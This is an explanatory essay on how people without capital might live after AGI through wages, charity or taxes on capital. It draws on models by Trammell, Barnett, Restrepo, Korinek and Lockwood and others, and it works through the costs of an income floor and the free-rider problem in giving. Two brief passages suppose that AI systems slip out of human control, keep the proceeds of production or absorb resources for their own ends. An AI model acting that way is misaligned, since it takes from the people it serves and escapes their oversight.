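# Charity, redistribution and paid work as incomes for people without capital after AGI

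## People without capital when machines can do all paid work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI, including robotics, that can do every economically valuable task at least as well as people can. If AGI were cheap, firms would have little reason to hire anyone, and most income would go to whoever owns the machines, firms and land. Economists define capital as everything productive besides human labour, such as machines, computers, buildings, claims on firms and sometimes land. Here, an owner is someone who can live on income from capital, and everyone else is a non-owner. Most people are non-owners, who live on their own wages, a relative's wages, or pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing wages.

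Three sources of income could replace ordinary jobs for people without capital. The wealthy could give money away. Democratic governments could tax owners of capital and pay everyone else. Owners who want a human teacher, cook or companion could keep paying for one, even where a machine does the task equally well.

### Why wages have supported most people so far

In the developed world, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 percent of total income (the capital share), and the rest has gone to wages (the labour share). *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains this with hammers and hands. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. As the rich accumulate hammers, each extra one earns less, while hands become more valuable because there are more hammers for them to use. Capital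 and labour are then gross complements, meaning that accumulating one of them lowers its share of income. When wealthy people keep saving, everyone who works also benefits.

The essay's second illustration is a desert where a few people own every oasis and live well because water is scarce. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but its price has fallen by an even larger factor, so their combined income is lower than when they started.

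Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital had been replacing labour in this sense for centuries, so saving by the rich had always widened inequality. Most economists disagreed, as does Trammell. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The direction of invention is also evidence against Piketty's view. If there were a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, a one percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as the same improvement in the workers. But inventors have mostly worked on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

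AGI removes the bottleneck. If robots can use the hammers, more robots and more hammers stay useful however many there are, and capital and labour become gross substitutes: accumulating capital now raises its share of income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the difference into a single exponent. In one version of their model, human work H and AI work AI combine into a total S:

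S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

AI work and human work are complements if ω is below zero and substitutes if it is between zero and one. Suppose β is one half and there is one unit of each kind of work, and then AI work grows tenfold while human work stays fixed. If ω = −1, AI's share of their combined earnings falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, and people's pay, measured in units of S, more than triples. If ω = 1, which means the two kinds of work add together, AI's share rises to 91 percent and people's pay doesn't change.

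If labour's share of income collapses, wages stop keeping pace with the economy, but they need not fall. Some jobs can also remain. Trammell's argument requires only that machine-made services be close enough substitutes that buyers do not shift their spending to human-made ones as the machine-made ones become plentiful. Whether buyers would do so is an open question.

### Who owns the capital

If income comes to depend on ownership, the current distribution of ownership matters a great deal. Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell gives 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. No direct estimate exists for shares in public companies, so the essay estimates one from group totals. The wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the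 public stock that households hold, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. That gives a coefficient of about 0.9, and probably more, because holdings within the top 1 percent are also very unequal.

According to the same essay, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. The gap has been widening. The top 1 percent held $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve data in Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). That was 31.7 percent of all household wealth and nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent held combined.

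If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, the Gini coefficient for income would rise toward that for wealth, about 0.75, as capital's share of income approached 100 percent. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The index-fund assumption is optimistic, because poorer people own different assets from richer people. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. A modest house near Kansas City, to use Trammell's example, does not help produce robots, chips or energy, and billionaires will not bid for it as they might for a famous beach. Company shares should do much better. Stakes in young private firms, which few small savers can buy, may do better still. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

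Housing that stays cheap hurts families whose only asset is a house, but the essay doesn't mention that it also helps people who have to rent.

It would also be harder for people without capital to acquire it. Today, someone who loses everything can go back to work and save. If almost all income came from capital, a family that sold its holdings and spent the money would have no wages to rebuild them. People who start without capital would likely remain without it, as would their children, unless someone gave them some.

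### How far wages could fall

Some economists argue that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up least to make, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 1,000 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook 50 meals. To cook one more meal, the AI gives up a tenth of a report, while the person gives up only a fiftieth. By this reasoning, the person should cook and buy reports, and so still has paid work.

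The job may pay very little. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, it can supply meals at a tenth of a cent each, so the person's 50 meals bring in five cents. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) explains that specialisation does not keep the price up, because a large enough trading partner goes on producing both goods and its costs set their prices. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that comparative advantage is consistent with wages too low to buy enough food to live on.

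The two disagree about whether wages would fall that low, or at least stress different cases. Barnett starts from a standard production function, Y = AL^aK^b, where Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour and K capital. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. Since a is below one, the wage falls as L grows, other things equal, and AGI amounts to an enormous increase in L. If AI workers multiply faster than the roads, factories and railways they need, human wages fall along with theirs. With a at 0.6, a tenfold rise in labour and no change in capital or technology cuts the wage to 40 percent of what it was.

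Other things would not be equal, as Barnett says. AGI would build infrastructure and make discoveries, and both raise wages. So the long-run argument turns on whatever nobody can build. Add land, W, to the formula:

Y = AL^aK^bW^c, with a + b + c = 1

Labour and capital can now keep doubling, but the supply of land is fixed, so each doubling adds proportionally less output. Land likewise limited farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, where population grew until the land could support no more people and wages returned to subsistence. Technology later improved faster than population grew. Barnett doubts that this can continue forever, since even 1 percent productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, scarce land and energy will again limit growth.

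When only humans can do the work, wages eventually stop falling, because workers who cannot eat die or have fewer children, and labour becomes scarce again. With AGI, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, and machines may need less energy than a human body. Machine owners could also outbid other people for the land that grows food. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people need not starve, since dividends, welfare and charity could support them.

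Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages but bleak about labour's share of income. In his model, a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, so labour's share goes to zero. By his figures, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, all the world's computers together do about 10^21, and the long-run ceiling may be 10^54. Even at the upper estimate for the brain, eight billion brains would provide less than one part in 10^26 of the computing power at that ceiling.

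Yet total wages end up higher than before AGI. The proof is a thought experiment in which a representative slice of the workforce moves to a zone without AGI and produces what it did before. In an efficient economy this move cannot raise total output, so those workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they do inside it. Their wages outside are therefore at least as high as before AGI. This result applies to workers as a group, and those in particular trades can still lose.

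The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone have to compete with machines for it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. He also points out that wages and land rents together would still rise, but people without land would not receive the rents.

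How soon a shortage of land would push wages down depends on land's share of income. Trammell puts the share going to natural resources at about 5 percent worldwide. If c is 0.05 in Barnett's formula and technology does not improve, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital together lowers the wage by 29 percent, and a millionfold expansion roughly halves it. Land's share would have to rise a long way before a shortage of land could push wages below subsistence. Trammell expects it to do so once solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world, but thinks that this may take a long time. This could support Barnett's hundred-year forecast, but his twenty-year forecast depends much more on AI workers multiplying faster than everything they work with. Barnett also thinks it plausible that wages would hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

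The models allow for wages above today's and for wages near zero, so a person without capital cannot plan on either. Neither outcome guarantees a particular person a living.

### Three sources of income

Growiec and colleagues write disposable income as the sum of after-tax income from capital, from AI services and from wages, plus a transfer from the state. For someone who owns nothing to speak of, the first two terms drop out. Their equation has no term for private gifts, so one has to be added:

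non-owner's income = wages + public transfers + gifts

Public transfers include a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, and dividends from a sovereign wealth fund, which is capital that the state owns. Under universal basic capital (UBC), the state gives each citizen income-earning assets as personal property. This is harder to classify because the recipient becomes a small owner, but the returns still count as public transfers because people received the assets through a political decision. Gifts are what individuals and foundations give without a legal duty to the recipient.

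Comparing charity, redistribution and paid work makes sense only if people stay in control of AI. If AI systems kept the proceeds, owners would have nothing to give, pay in tax or spend on human workers. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI take the gains. Property rights also have to survive, or there would be no settled class of owners. The last assumption is that output grows to many times its present level. In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing power, and faster if AI also does scientific research.

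Such growth can end absolute poverty while deepening relative poverty. People are absolutely poor if their income does not buy a fixed list of necessities, and relatively poor if it is a small fraction of what others have. Restrepo's workers escape absolute poverty because their wages rise, but they become relatively poor as their share of total income shrinks toward zero. The inequality measures of Growiec and colleagues are scale-free, meaning that they do not change when everyone's income doubles, so they can track relative poverty but not absolute poverty. An income floor, the yearly income below which no one is to fall, addresses only absolute poverty.

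### What an income floor would cost

An income floor of $10,000 a year for each of 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion a year. That is about 70 percent of a world output of $115 trillion, a figure between the IMF's totals for 2024 and 2025. The share would fall to about 7 percent if output were ten times larger and 0.7 percent if it were a hundred times larger.

The output figure has since risen. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projected $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the IMF's October forecasts, puts it just above $128 trillion. At $128 trillion, the floor takes 62.5 percent of today's world output. No one could collect and hand out that much while people still had to be paid to work.

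Those percentages assume a payment to everybody, including owners of capital. Topping up only the people below the line would cost less. The percentages also depend on the exchange rate, because a dollar buys more in a poor country. The IMF puts world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion, adjusted for local prices. A floor of $10,000, adjusted the same way, would take 36 percent of that.

With enough growth, the cost of the income floor becomes small relative to almost any large flow of income. At ten times today's output, it is 6.25 percent of income, slightly more than the 5 percent that now goes to natural resources. At a hundred times, it is 0.625 percent. Average output per person would then be $1.6 million, so someone living on the income floor would have less than a hundredth of the average, but could still afford enough food if prices had not risen.

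Prices may not stay constant as output grows. Suppose rent takes up $3,000 of the $10,000 and rises in proportion to output, while all other prices stay the same. If output grows tenfold, rent rises to $30,000, three times the floor. Each person would then need $37,000 to keep the same home and buy the same goods. The table shows both cases.

| World output | Output per person | Cost of the floor if prices hold | Cost of the same living standard if rents rise with output |
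|---|---|---|---|
| $128 trillion (2026) | $16,000 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Ten times larger | $160,000 | 6.25% | 23% |
| A hundred times larger | $1.6 million | 0.6% | 19% |

In the last column, growth never brings the cost below about 19 percent of output, because the $3,000 of rent is 19 percent of today's output per person and rises in step with output. A modest tax on capital, or perhaps charity, could cover a cost of 0.6 percent, but 19 percent would take much more.

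Which column is closer to the truth depends on why homes are expensive. Trammell attributes most of a typical house's value to the building and, in cities, to the people nearby. Machines can put up buildings, and bare land is cheap in places. The price of the median American house, $411,000, buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. This makes steady prices more likely, at least for people willing to live where land is plentiful. But if natural resources just keep their 5 percent share of income while output grows tenfold, the total paid for them also grows tenfold, and some of that increase will raise rents and the prices of food and energy.

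People without capital would be in danger if the machines Barnett describes competed with farms for land. Wages would fall toward zero while food prices rose, so gifts and transfers would have to cover a larger share of a higher cost of living. However rich the world had become, a guaranteed minimum income would be inadequate in this case unless it rose with the prices of housing, food and energy.

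## The case that charity would be enough

The argument for relying on charity is that AGI would make owners of capital far richer than anyone is today, and they would spend a shrinking share of that wealth on themselves. At least some of them would care about other people, and a small fraction of the total wealth, given by a few of them, would be enough to support everyone who has no capital.

Here, charity is "enough" if it keeps people above an income floor. Gifts of 1 percent from owners would not make incomes equal. Trammell thinks that unless the rich become "unprecedentedly philanthropic", only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Someone can accept that and still expect charity to end poverty.

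### Sixteen doublings and a moon

Rudolf Laine, whose writing helped inspire the online worry about a "permanent underclass", considered a pessimistic scenario in which only the United States captures the wealth from AI, its government does nothing for the rest of the world, and American billionaires give away 1 percent of what they own. He calculated that once their wealth had doubled 16 times, measured by what it buys for human needs, that 1 percent would give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

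The arithmetic is correct. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people costs $4,000 trillion, so the billionaires would need $400,000 trillion for the gift to be 1 percent of their wealth. Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by 65,536, which Laine rounds to 70,000, so American billionaires would have to start with about $6 trillion. That is plausible, since the richest 1 percent of American households held $55 trillion in 2025, roughly nine times as much.

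How long this takes depends on growth. Laine has in mind an economy that doubles in months. If it doubled every six months, this would take eight years. It would take 42 years at 30 percent annual growth and about 375 years at 3 percent.

An income floor also doesn't require a grant of $500,000 up front. Invested at a return of 2 percent above inflation, that grant would pay $10,000 a year forever. If the billionaires instead gave 1 percent of their wealth every year, and the money only had to cover that year's $10,000 for everyone, 11 doublings would be enough.

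Laine was not recommending charity. The main worry in the essay was that states would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed. Laine also warned that even material comfort could be at risk if growth were slower, or if the arrival of AI left much of the world powerless.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the case for charity as a joke in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they are missing their last chance to get rich. Alexander thinks oligarchs capture everything in only a small share of futures, a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of abundance. Even in those futures, he argues, his readers will be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. Their worst case,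 he jokes, is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

Charity could be enough even if most of the rich are selfish, as long as a few are not. At a hundred times today's output and with unchanged prices, people who give away a tenth of their income could pay for a $10,000 floor if together they received 6.25 percent of all income. At a thousand times today's output they would need only 0.625 percent, which a handful of people might well have. But if rising rents kept the cost of the floor at 19 percent of world income or more, donations would not cover it even if every owner on Earth gave a tenth.

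### What else owners might want

The argument depends on satiation, the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing to its buyer's welfare. People's wants for food and houses satiate quickly, but other wants may not. In his earlier essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander entertains the idea that a little redistribution plus private charity might let the poor "live like kings". But he also imagines owners with wants that may be harder to satiate, such as ruling colony worlds or using artificial wombs and robot nannies to raise thousands or even millions of children.

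*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example of a desire that never runs out. It imagines a person who gets less from each extra dollar of ordinary goods but values each new simulated copy of themselves as much as the last. This person spends $400 on ordinary goods and every further dollar on copies. They also care very slightly about a cause that everyone shares. If one such person owned all of the world's $100 trillion, they would give the cause nothing. If ten billion such people divided the money equally and could act together, they would give the cause $99 trillion.

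So greater wealth does not by itself lead people to give more. Much depends on whether owners have a private project that can absorb any amount of money. Forethought also considers people who want only a fixed amount for themselves and give away the rest without prompting.

Most people today seem to fit neither description. They give a roughly fixed share of what they have, and Forethought notes that they rarely give more when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar. If future owners do the same, their gifts will grow as their fortunes grow, so the argument for charity doesn't need satiation. Whether charity would be enough then depends on how large a share they give.

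### Why generous owners may give too little

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) considered private charity in many ways the most desirable remedy for poverty, but he saw why it might fall short. People who are distressed by poverty benefit when it shrinks, whoever pays, so each might be willing to give only if assured that everyone else would too. Public pressure can provide that assurance in a small community, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. For that reason Friedman accepted a tax-funded income floor, even though he opposed big government.

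Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, applied the idea to poverty relief with two characters, Mutt, who has $10,000 a year, and Jeff, who has $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, he can gain by giving Jeff money until he would rather keep the next dollar. Both men end up better off, and with only two of them Mutt would probably give unprompted. When many people are in Mutt's position, each benefits from what the others give Jeff, so each can leave the giving to them.

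A small model shows how much this matters. Each of n owners has wealth W and gives away g. An owner cares about the money left over, W − g, and about the total that all the owners give, G:

satisfaction = ln(W − g) + a ln(G)

The logarithms make each extra dollar count for less than the one before, and a measures concern for the poor. An owner acting alone takes the others' gifts as given and stops when a dollar kept is worth as much as a dollar donated, which happens when 1/(W − g) = a/G. Since the owners are identical, G = ng, and so:

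g/W = a/(n + a)

With a = 0.1 and 100 owners, each gives 0.1 percent of their wealth.

Now suppose the owners adopt a common rule, so that all of them give the same amount. Raising the rule by a dollar costs each owner a dollar and adds n dollars to the total. The best rule satisfies 1/(W − g) = an/G, which leads to:

g/W = a/(1 + a)

Under the common rule, each owner gives 9.1 percent, which is 91 times as much as before, even though their concern for the poor hasn't changed. By the formula, moving to this rule is worth as much to each owner as a 43 percent increase in personal spending. But if 99 owners keep to the rule, the hundredth does best by giving nothing, because that lowers total giving by only 1 percent and saves the owner the whole 9.1 percent.

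Adding owners barely raises total giving when they act separately. If each owner has $1 trillion, one owner gives $91 billion and a hundred give just under $100 billion in total. The total never exceeds $100 billion, however many owners there are. Under the common rule, a hundred owners would give $9.1 trillion.

Unequal fortunes reduce the number of donors further. If the richest owner has $1 trillion and nobody else has more than $900 billion, the richest gives $91 billion and the rest give nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that, in such models generally, the fraction of people who contribute falls toward zero as the economy grows.

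Even quite altruistic people can give nothing. In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. Each noble therefore values giving a coin away only a hundredth as much as keeping it. If a tax makes all thousand nobles contribute, each gets a thousand times as much benefit for every coin they give up, so every noble favours a 90 percent income tax with the proceeds shared equally. Christiano is answering the libertarian claim that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes, and he calls coercion "an active ingredient" in what the state does for the hungry.

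Forethought doubts that a large group of owners could bind themselves to give through an assurance contract, in which people agree to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal or misjudgment is enough to make the deal fail. Lowering the threshold to 90 percent lets each person hope to be among the 10 percent who don't pay. With advanced technology, someone who saw such a deal coming might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the cause, and leave the others to pay.

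But Forethought's calculations cover groups of thousands to tens of millions. If AGI leaves most capital with a few dozen people who know one another, they may be closer to Friedman's small community, and a promise among them would be easier to make and check. Concentration also weakens the temptation to free-ride, which disappears when there is only one owner. Forethought likewise finds that, for several kinds of preferences, one person holding everything would give more to shared causes than many people acting separately, so charity may work best when everyone else depends on the fewest donors.

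### Donors who value their own gift

Real donors behave differently from the owners in this model. In surveys from the 1980s, over 85 percent of American households gave to charity, though the theory predicts that only the very rich would. Donors also don't cut their gifts dollar for dollar when a government spends more on the same cause.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, explains this by supposing that people value their own act of giving as well as its effect on the recipient. Economists call this warm-glow giving. In the model, an owner with no other motive cares about g, their own gift, where the earlier owners cared about G:

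satisfaction = ln(W − g) + a ln(g)

The solution is again g/W = a/(1 + a), which does not depend on n, the number of owners. With a = 0.1, each owner gives 9.1 percent however many others there are. Owners can't free-ride on each other's gifts, because each gets the warm glow only from their own giving.

This would rescue charity if warm glow were a strong motive. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie measured its strength with an experiment in *Why Do People Give?* (2014). They paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire, and let the participant buy books for the Red Cross to give the child. The only other donors were the experimenters, who varied their own contribution. If a dollar is moved from the participant's budget to the experimenters' gift, a pure altruist should give exactly a dollar less, because the child then gets the same books. Participants gave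 97 cents less when the experimenters were contributing little, and 82 cents less when they were contributing a lot. From these responses, the researchers estimated that warm glow had on average less than a twentieth of the weight of altruism, although 9 percent of participants seemed to care only about warm glow.

Even a weak warm glow makes a difference among many donors. Give it a weight of b alongside concern for the total:

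g/W = (a/n + b)/(1 + a/n + b)

As the number of owners grows, a/n approaches zero and b stays the same. If the two weights add up to 0.1 and b is a twentieth of a, each of 100 owners gives 0.57 percent. That is nearly six times what pure altruists would give on their own and a sixteenth of what they would give under a common rule.

The table below compares these shares with the cost of a $10,000 floor for all 8 billion people. It treats W as a year's income and assumes that equally rich owners receive all the income in the world and that prices stay the same. The larger group has about as many people as there are billionaires today.

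| What decides the gift | Share given by each of 100 owners | Output needed to pay for the floor | Share given by each of 3,000 owners | Output needed to pay for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the poor, acting alone | 0.1% | 626 times today's | 0.003% | about 19,000 times today's |
| The same, with a weak warm glow | 0.57% | 110 times today's | 0.48% | 131 times today's |
| Warm glow only, or a common rule | 9.1% | 7 times today's | 9.1% | 7 times today's |

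If prices hold, free-riding only delays the day when gifts cover the floor, though with thousands of pure altruists giving, the delay could be very long. But gifts don't cover the floor in any row of the table if rents keep its cost at 19 percent of output or more.

The experiment may understate how much warm glow would matter to billionaires. Each participant was one of only two donors to a particular child and could see that the gift made a difference, which is when altruism should be strongest. It should be weaker in someone giving alongside thousands of others, because one donor's money makes little difference to the cause. But donors can get as much warm glow from funding a university library as from funding an income floor, so the motive could sustain plenty of giving that never reaches the poor. How much does reach them has to be judged from actual pledges.

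### Giving as a condition of cooperation

Owners might also enforce generosity on one another. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners value each other's cooperation but cooperate only with those who make an annual transfer to the rest of the population. An owner who skipped the payment would save some money but could lose business partners and allies. Trammell and Ho point out that taxation already works in a similar way. When one rich citizen evades tax, the others' taxes fund the legal system that forces that citizen to pay.

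The hundred owners from the model could sustain such an arrangement fairly easily. Each would give 9.1 percent a year for as long as everyone else did, and after any lapse they would all go back to acting alone. An owner who cheated would gain for one year and then lose the benefits of the common rule every year afterwards. With a = 0.1, the owners keep giving as long as they value next year's satisfaction at least 21 percent as much as this year's, and most people value it more than that.

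But the same owners could just as easily settle into giving 0.1 percent each, and then none of them would gain by giving more alone. Which level they settle on depends on what they expect of one another, and they base those expectations on what everyone has done so far. This is why Trammell and Ho think a shock to the "history of play" could end the arrangement. After a market crash, for instance, several large owners might miss a payment. If the others retaliate by stopping theirs, the transfers collapse, but if they don't retaliate, everyone learns that missing a payment is safe.

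Trammell and Ho also worry that the wealthy might renegotiate. The recipients are not a party to the bargain, so owners can change it without them. If the founders' heirs cared a tenth as much about the poor, a would fall to 0.01, and the rule they would all choose would drop from 9.1 percent to 1 percent. Heirs who didn't care at all could abolish the transfer, keep cooperating on everything else, and all be richer.

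Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on a philanthropic equilibrium, but they say that people who are especially unconcerned about politics after AGI may be content with norms of philanthropy.

### When charity would be enough

The price of necessities matters most. If housing, food and energy stay about as cheap as they are now, owners who care only modestly about others can pay for the floor once the world is rich enough. If rents rise in step with output, owners would have to agree on a common rule of at least 19 percent. That would require a, their concern for the poor, to be about 0.23, more than double the value assumed so far.

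Growth also has to be fast enough. When output is twice today's, a floor for everyone costs 31 percent of it, and owners who give 9.1 percent cover less than a third of that cost. They can cover all of it only once output is about seven times today's, which takes a little over seven years at 30 percent growth a year and 65 years at 3 percent. People who lost their wages early in that period would need savings or public transfers until then.

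The owners then need a reason to give this much. It would be enough if they all followed a shared rule on giving, got a strong warm glow from it, or had little else they wanted. None of these is far-fetched, but a warm glow as weak as the one in the experiment would pay for the income floor only after output had grown a hundredfold.

Yearly gifts also have to continue for as long as people need them, even if markets crash or donors' heirs change their minds. Laine's version largely avoids this problem by giving people capital. People who received $500,000 each would not need another gift, provided they kept the money invested and the law protected it. One generation of generous donors could be enough, apart from providing for children born later. But this version needs much more money up front. Grants for everyone would cost $4,000 trillion, or 31 times what the world now produces in a year.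 If output were a thousand times today's, they would cost about 3 percent of one year's production.

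## The case for redistribution by democratic governments

A tax solves the free-rider problem that holds back charity. If a legislature requires owners to pay 9.1 percent, all of them pay it, including those who don't care about the poor, and no owner has to rely on the others' promises to give.

Governments already handle sums of this size. The economists Korinek and Lockwood estimate in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that US taxes come to about a quarter of national output. If governments everywhere collected that share of an economy ten times today's size, they would raise four times the cost of a $10,000 floor for every person at today's prices. If rents rose in step with output, they could still just about pay for the floor, but they would have almost nothing left for schools, roads and courts.

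Taxes are limited today mainly because people work less when they keep less of what they earn. Trammell expects this limit to disappear once machines do the work and run the firms, since governments will no longer have to let people keep a large share of their income to encourage effort and enterprise. Trammell also takes up Piketty's argument that many people accept that a surgeon should earn more than a porter, but see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved. Governments might therefore be able to tax capital income heavily without making it easier to override personal rights in general.

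Scott Alexander expects voters to reason the same way. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that people who oppose wealth taxes while growth depends on capitalism may change their minds when they face "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He thinks it "pretty likely" that a government still answerable to voters would step in, and points out that high enough taxes on capital would eventually make everyone equal. But he also notes that powerful campaigners are already fighting for a wealth tax and losing. One response he considers is leaving the tax to future voters and working to keep the government democratic until then. It remains uncertain whether democracies would keep paying people whose work they no longer need.

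### What governments could still tax

Rich countries now rely mostly on taxing wages, and this source dries up as labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a wage tax could raise. Let α be capital's share of income, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay drops:

largest possible revenue, as a share of output = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

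If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income. It drops to 9.5 percent when capital receives 90 percent, and to 1 percent when capital receives 99 percent. Reaching that last ceiling would require a 99.5 percent tax on wages. One percent of a vastly larger output could still be a lot of money, but the government would be taking it from the people it wants to help.

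Owners pay a consumption tax whenever they spend, whatever the source of their income. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. At a rate of 25 percent, goods priced at $100 cost $125, so everyone's wages and savings buy a fifth less. People can't avoid this by saving, because they will pay the same rate whenever they spend the money. Once there are no wages, the tax falls only on existing wealth. In the model, a government could then bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked by raising the rate far enough and sharing out the proceeds.

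In practice, very high consumption tax rates would encourage people to evade the tax or make things at home, which is easier for someone who owns robots. The tax would also collect little from owners who have plenty to give away because they want little for themselves. Someone who spends only $10 million a year pays tax on $10 million, however many trillions they reinvest.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing capital directly in that case. They mainly have in mind AI systems that absorb resources for their own purposes, but they say the reasoning could also apply to a few owners who already consume nearly all they want. They compare the problem to harvesting, because a higher tax gives people more to consume now but slows the growth of capital. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. In a variant where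 capital earns 20 percent a year and people are less willing to wait for the gains, the best rate is about 11 percent.

Growiec and colleagues also come down in favour of taxing capital. In their model, output Y requires both physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and cognitive work S, which AI can eventually supply without people:

Y = (aK^θ + (1 − a)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

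Because the two inputs are complements, the scarcer one receives most of the income. Companies can copy AI software almost instantly onto any machine that can run it, so the machines are the scarce input. The share of income that goes to physical capital rises toward 100 percent, while the shares for human work and AI software fall toward zero.

For this reason, a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies sell AI output, could reduce inequality at first but would soon become less effective. Growiec and colleagues think the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are UBC and a UBI funded by taxes on capital. A UBI on its own leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged, so its effect depends on who pays for it. The payment also has to grow with capital income, because a fixed sum would soon be trivial in a fast-growing economy.

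Korinek and Lockwood approve of taxing the AI tokens that consumers buy for their own use, but not those that businesses use to make other things, since taxing those would discourage production. They object to taxes on computers and robots for the same reason, at least while consumption taxes still work.

Land is easier to tax than machines because landlords can't move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a government can't collect more than the land earns. Trammell explains that if the yearly tax on an acre exceeded the highest rent anyone would pay for it, nobody would want to own it. If natural resources keep their 5 percent share of income, taxing away that whole share would pay for the income floor once world output was 12.5 times today's, provided prices held steady. The tax would do little to limit inequality, since it would leave the other 95 percent of income untouched.

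A land tax would also raise more money when the floor became more expensive. If the typical $3,000 rent in the earlier example grew as fast as output, landlords would collect about 19 percent of world output from housing the world's people. If most of that rent were for scarce land rather than buildings, a tax on it could cover most of the cost of the floor.

Other things that are hard to reproduce could play a similar role. Korinek and Lockwood mention radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and unique datasets, as well as the extra profits of monopolies. In principle, a government can take any return beyond what investors needed to go ahead without discouraging investment, but it is hard to tell such a return from a reward for taking risks.

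Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on wealth do, because people care less about what their heirs receive than about what they will spend themselves. Trammell cites research finding that around half of inherited money is left over because someone died sooner than they had planned for. Trammell would tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. But an inheritance tax collects nothing until an owner dies, so it would raise no money from the immortal plutocrats Alexander imagines.

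Governments could also charge for machines before anyone builds them. Growiec and colleagues discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which countries cap the number of robots and computers, auction permits and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". This works much like a capital tax, but it is harder to evade because firms pay up front.

### What a capital tax costs in growth

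Today, growth in rich countries comes mainly from better technology, so a tax that reduces saving does limited damage to the growth rate. Trammell warns that this would change once robots could build robots, because growth would then depend directly on how much owners reinvest.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose output is always A times capital, so that twice as many machines produce twice as much. Owners save a share s of their after-tax income, a fraction d of capital wears out every year, and the government takes a share t of output and gives it to people who spend it all. Then:

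growth = s(1 − t)A − d

With A = 0.5, s = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the economy grows by 20 percent a year without a tax and by 14 percent with a 20 percent tax. After 20 years, output is about 38 times its starting level without the tax and 14 times with it. A tax of two thirds would stop growth.

An income floor alone would need a much lower tax. If output were ten times today's and prices held steady, a 6.25 percent tax would cover the floor and would reduce growth from 20 percent to about 18 percent. The rate could then fall as the economy grew. A capital tax high enough to make incomes roughly equal would slow growth far more.

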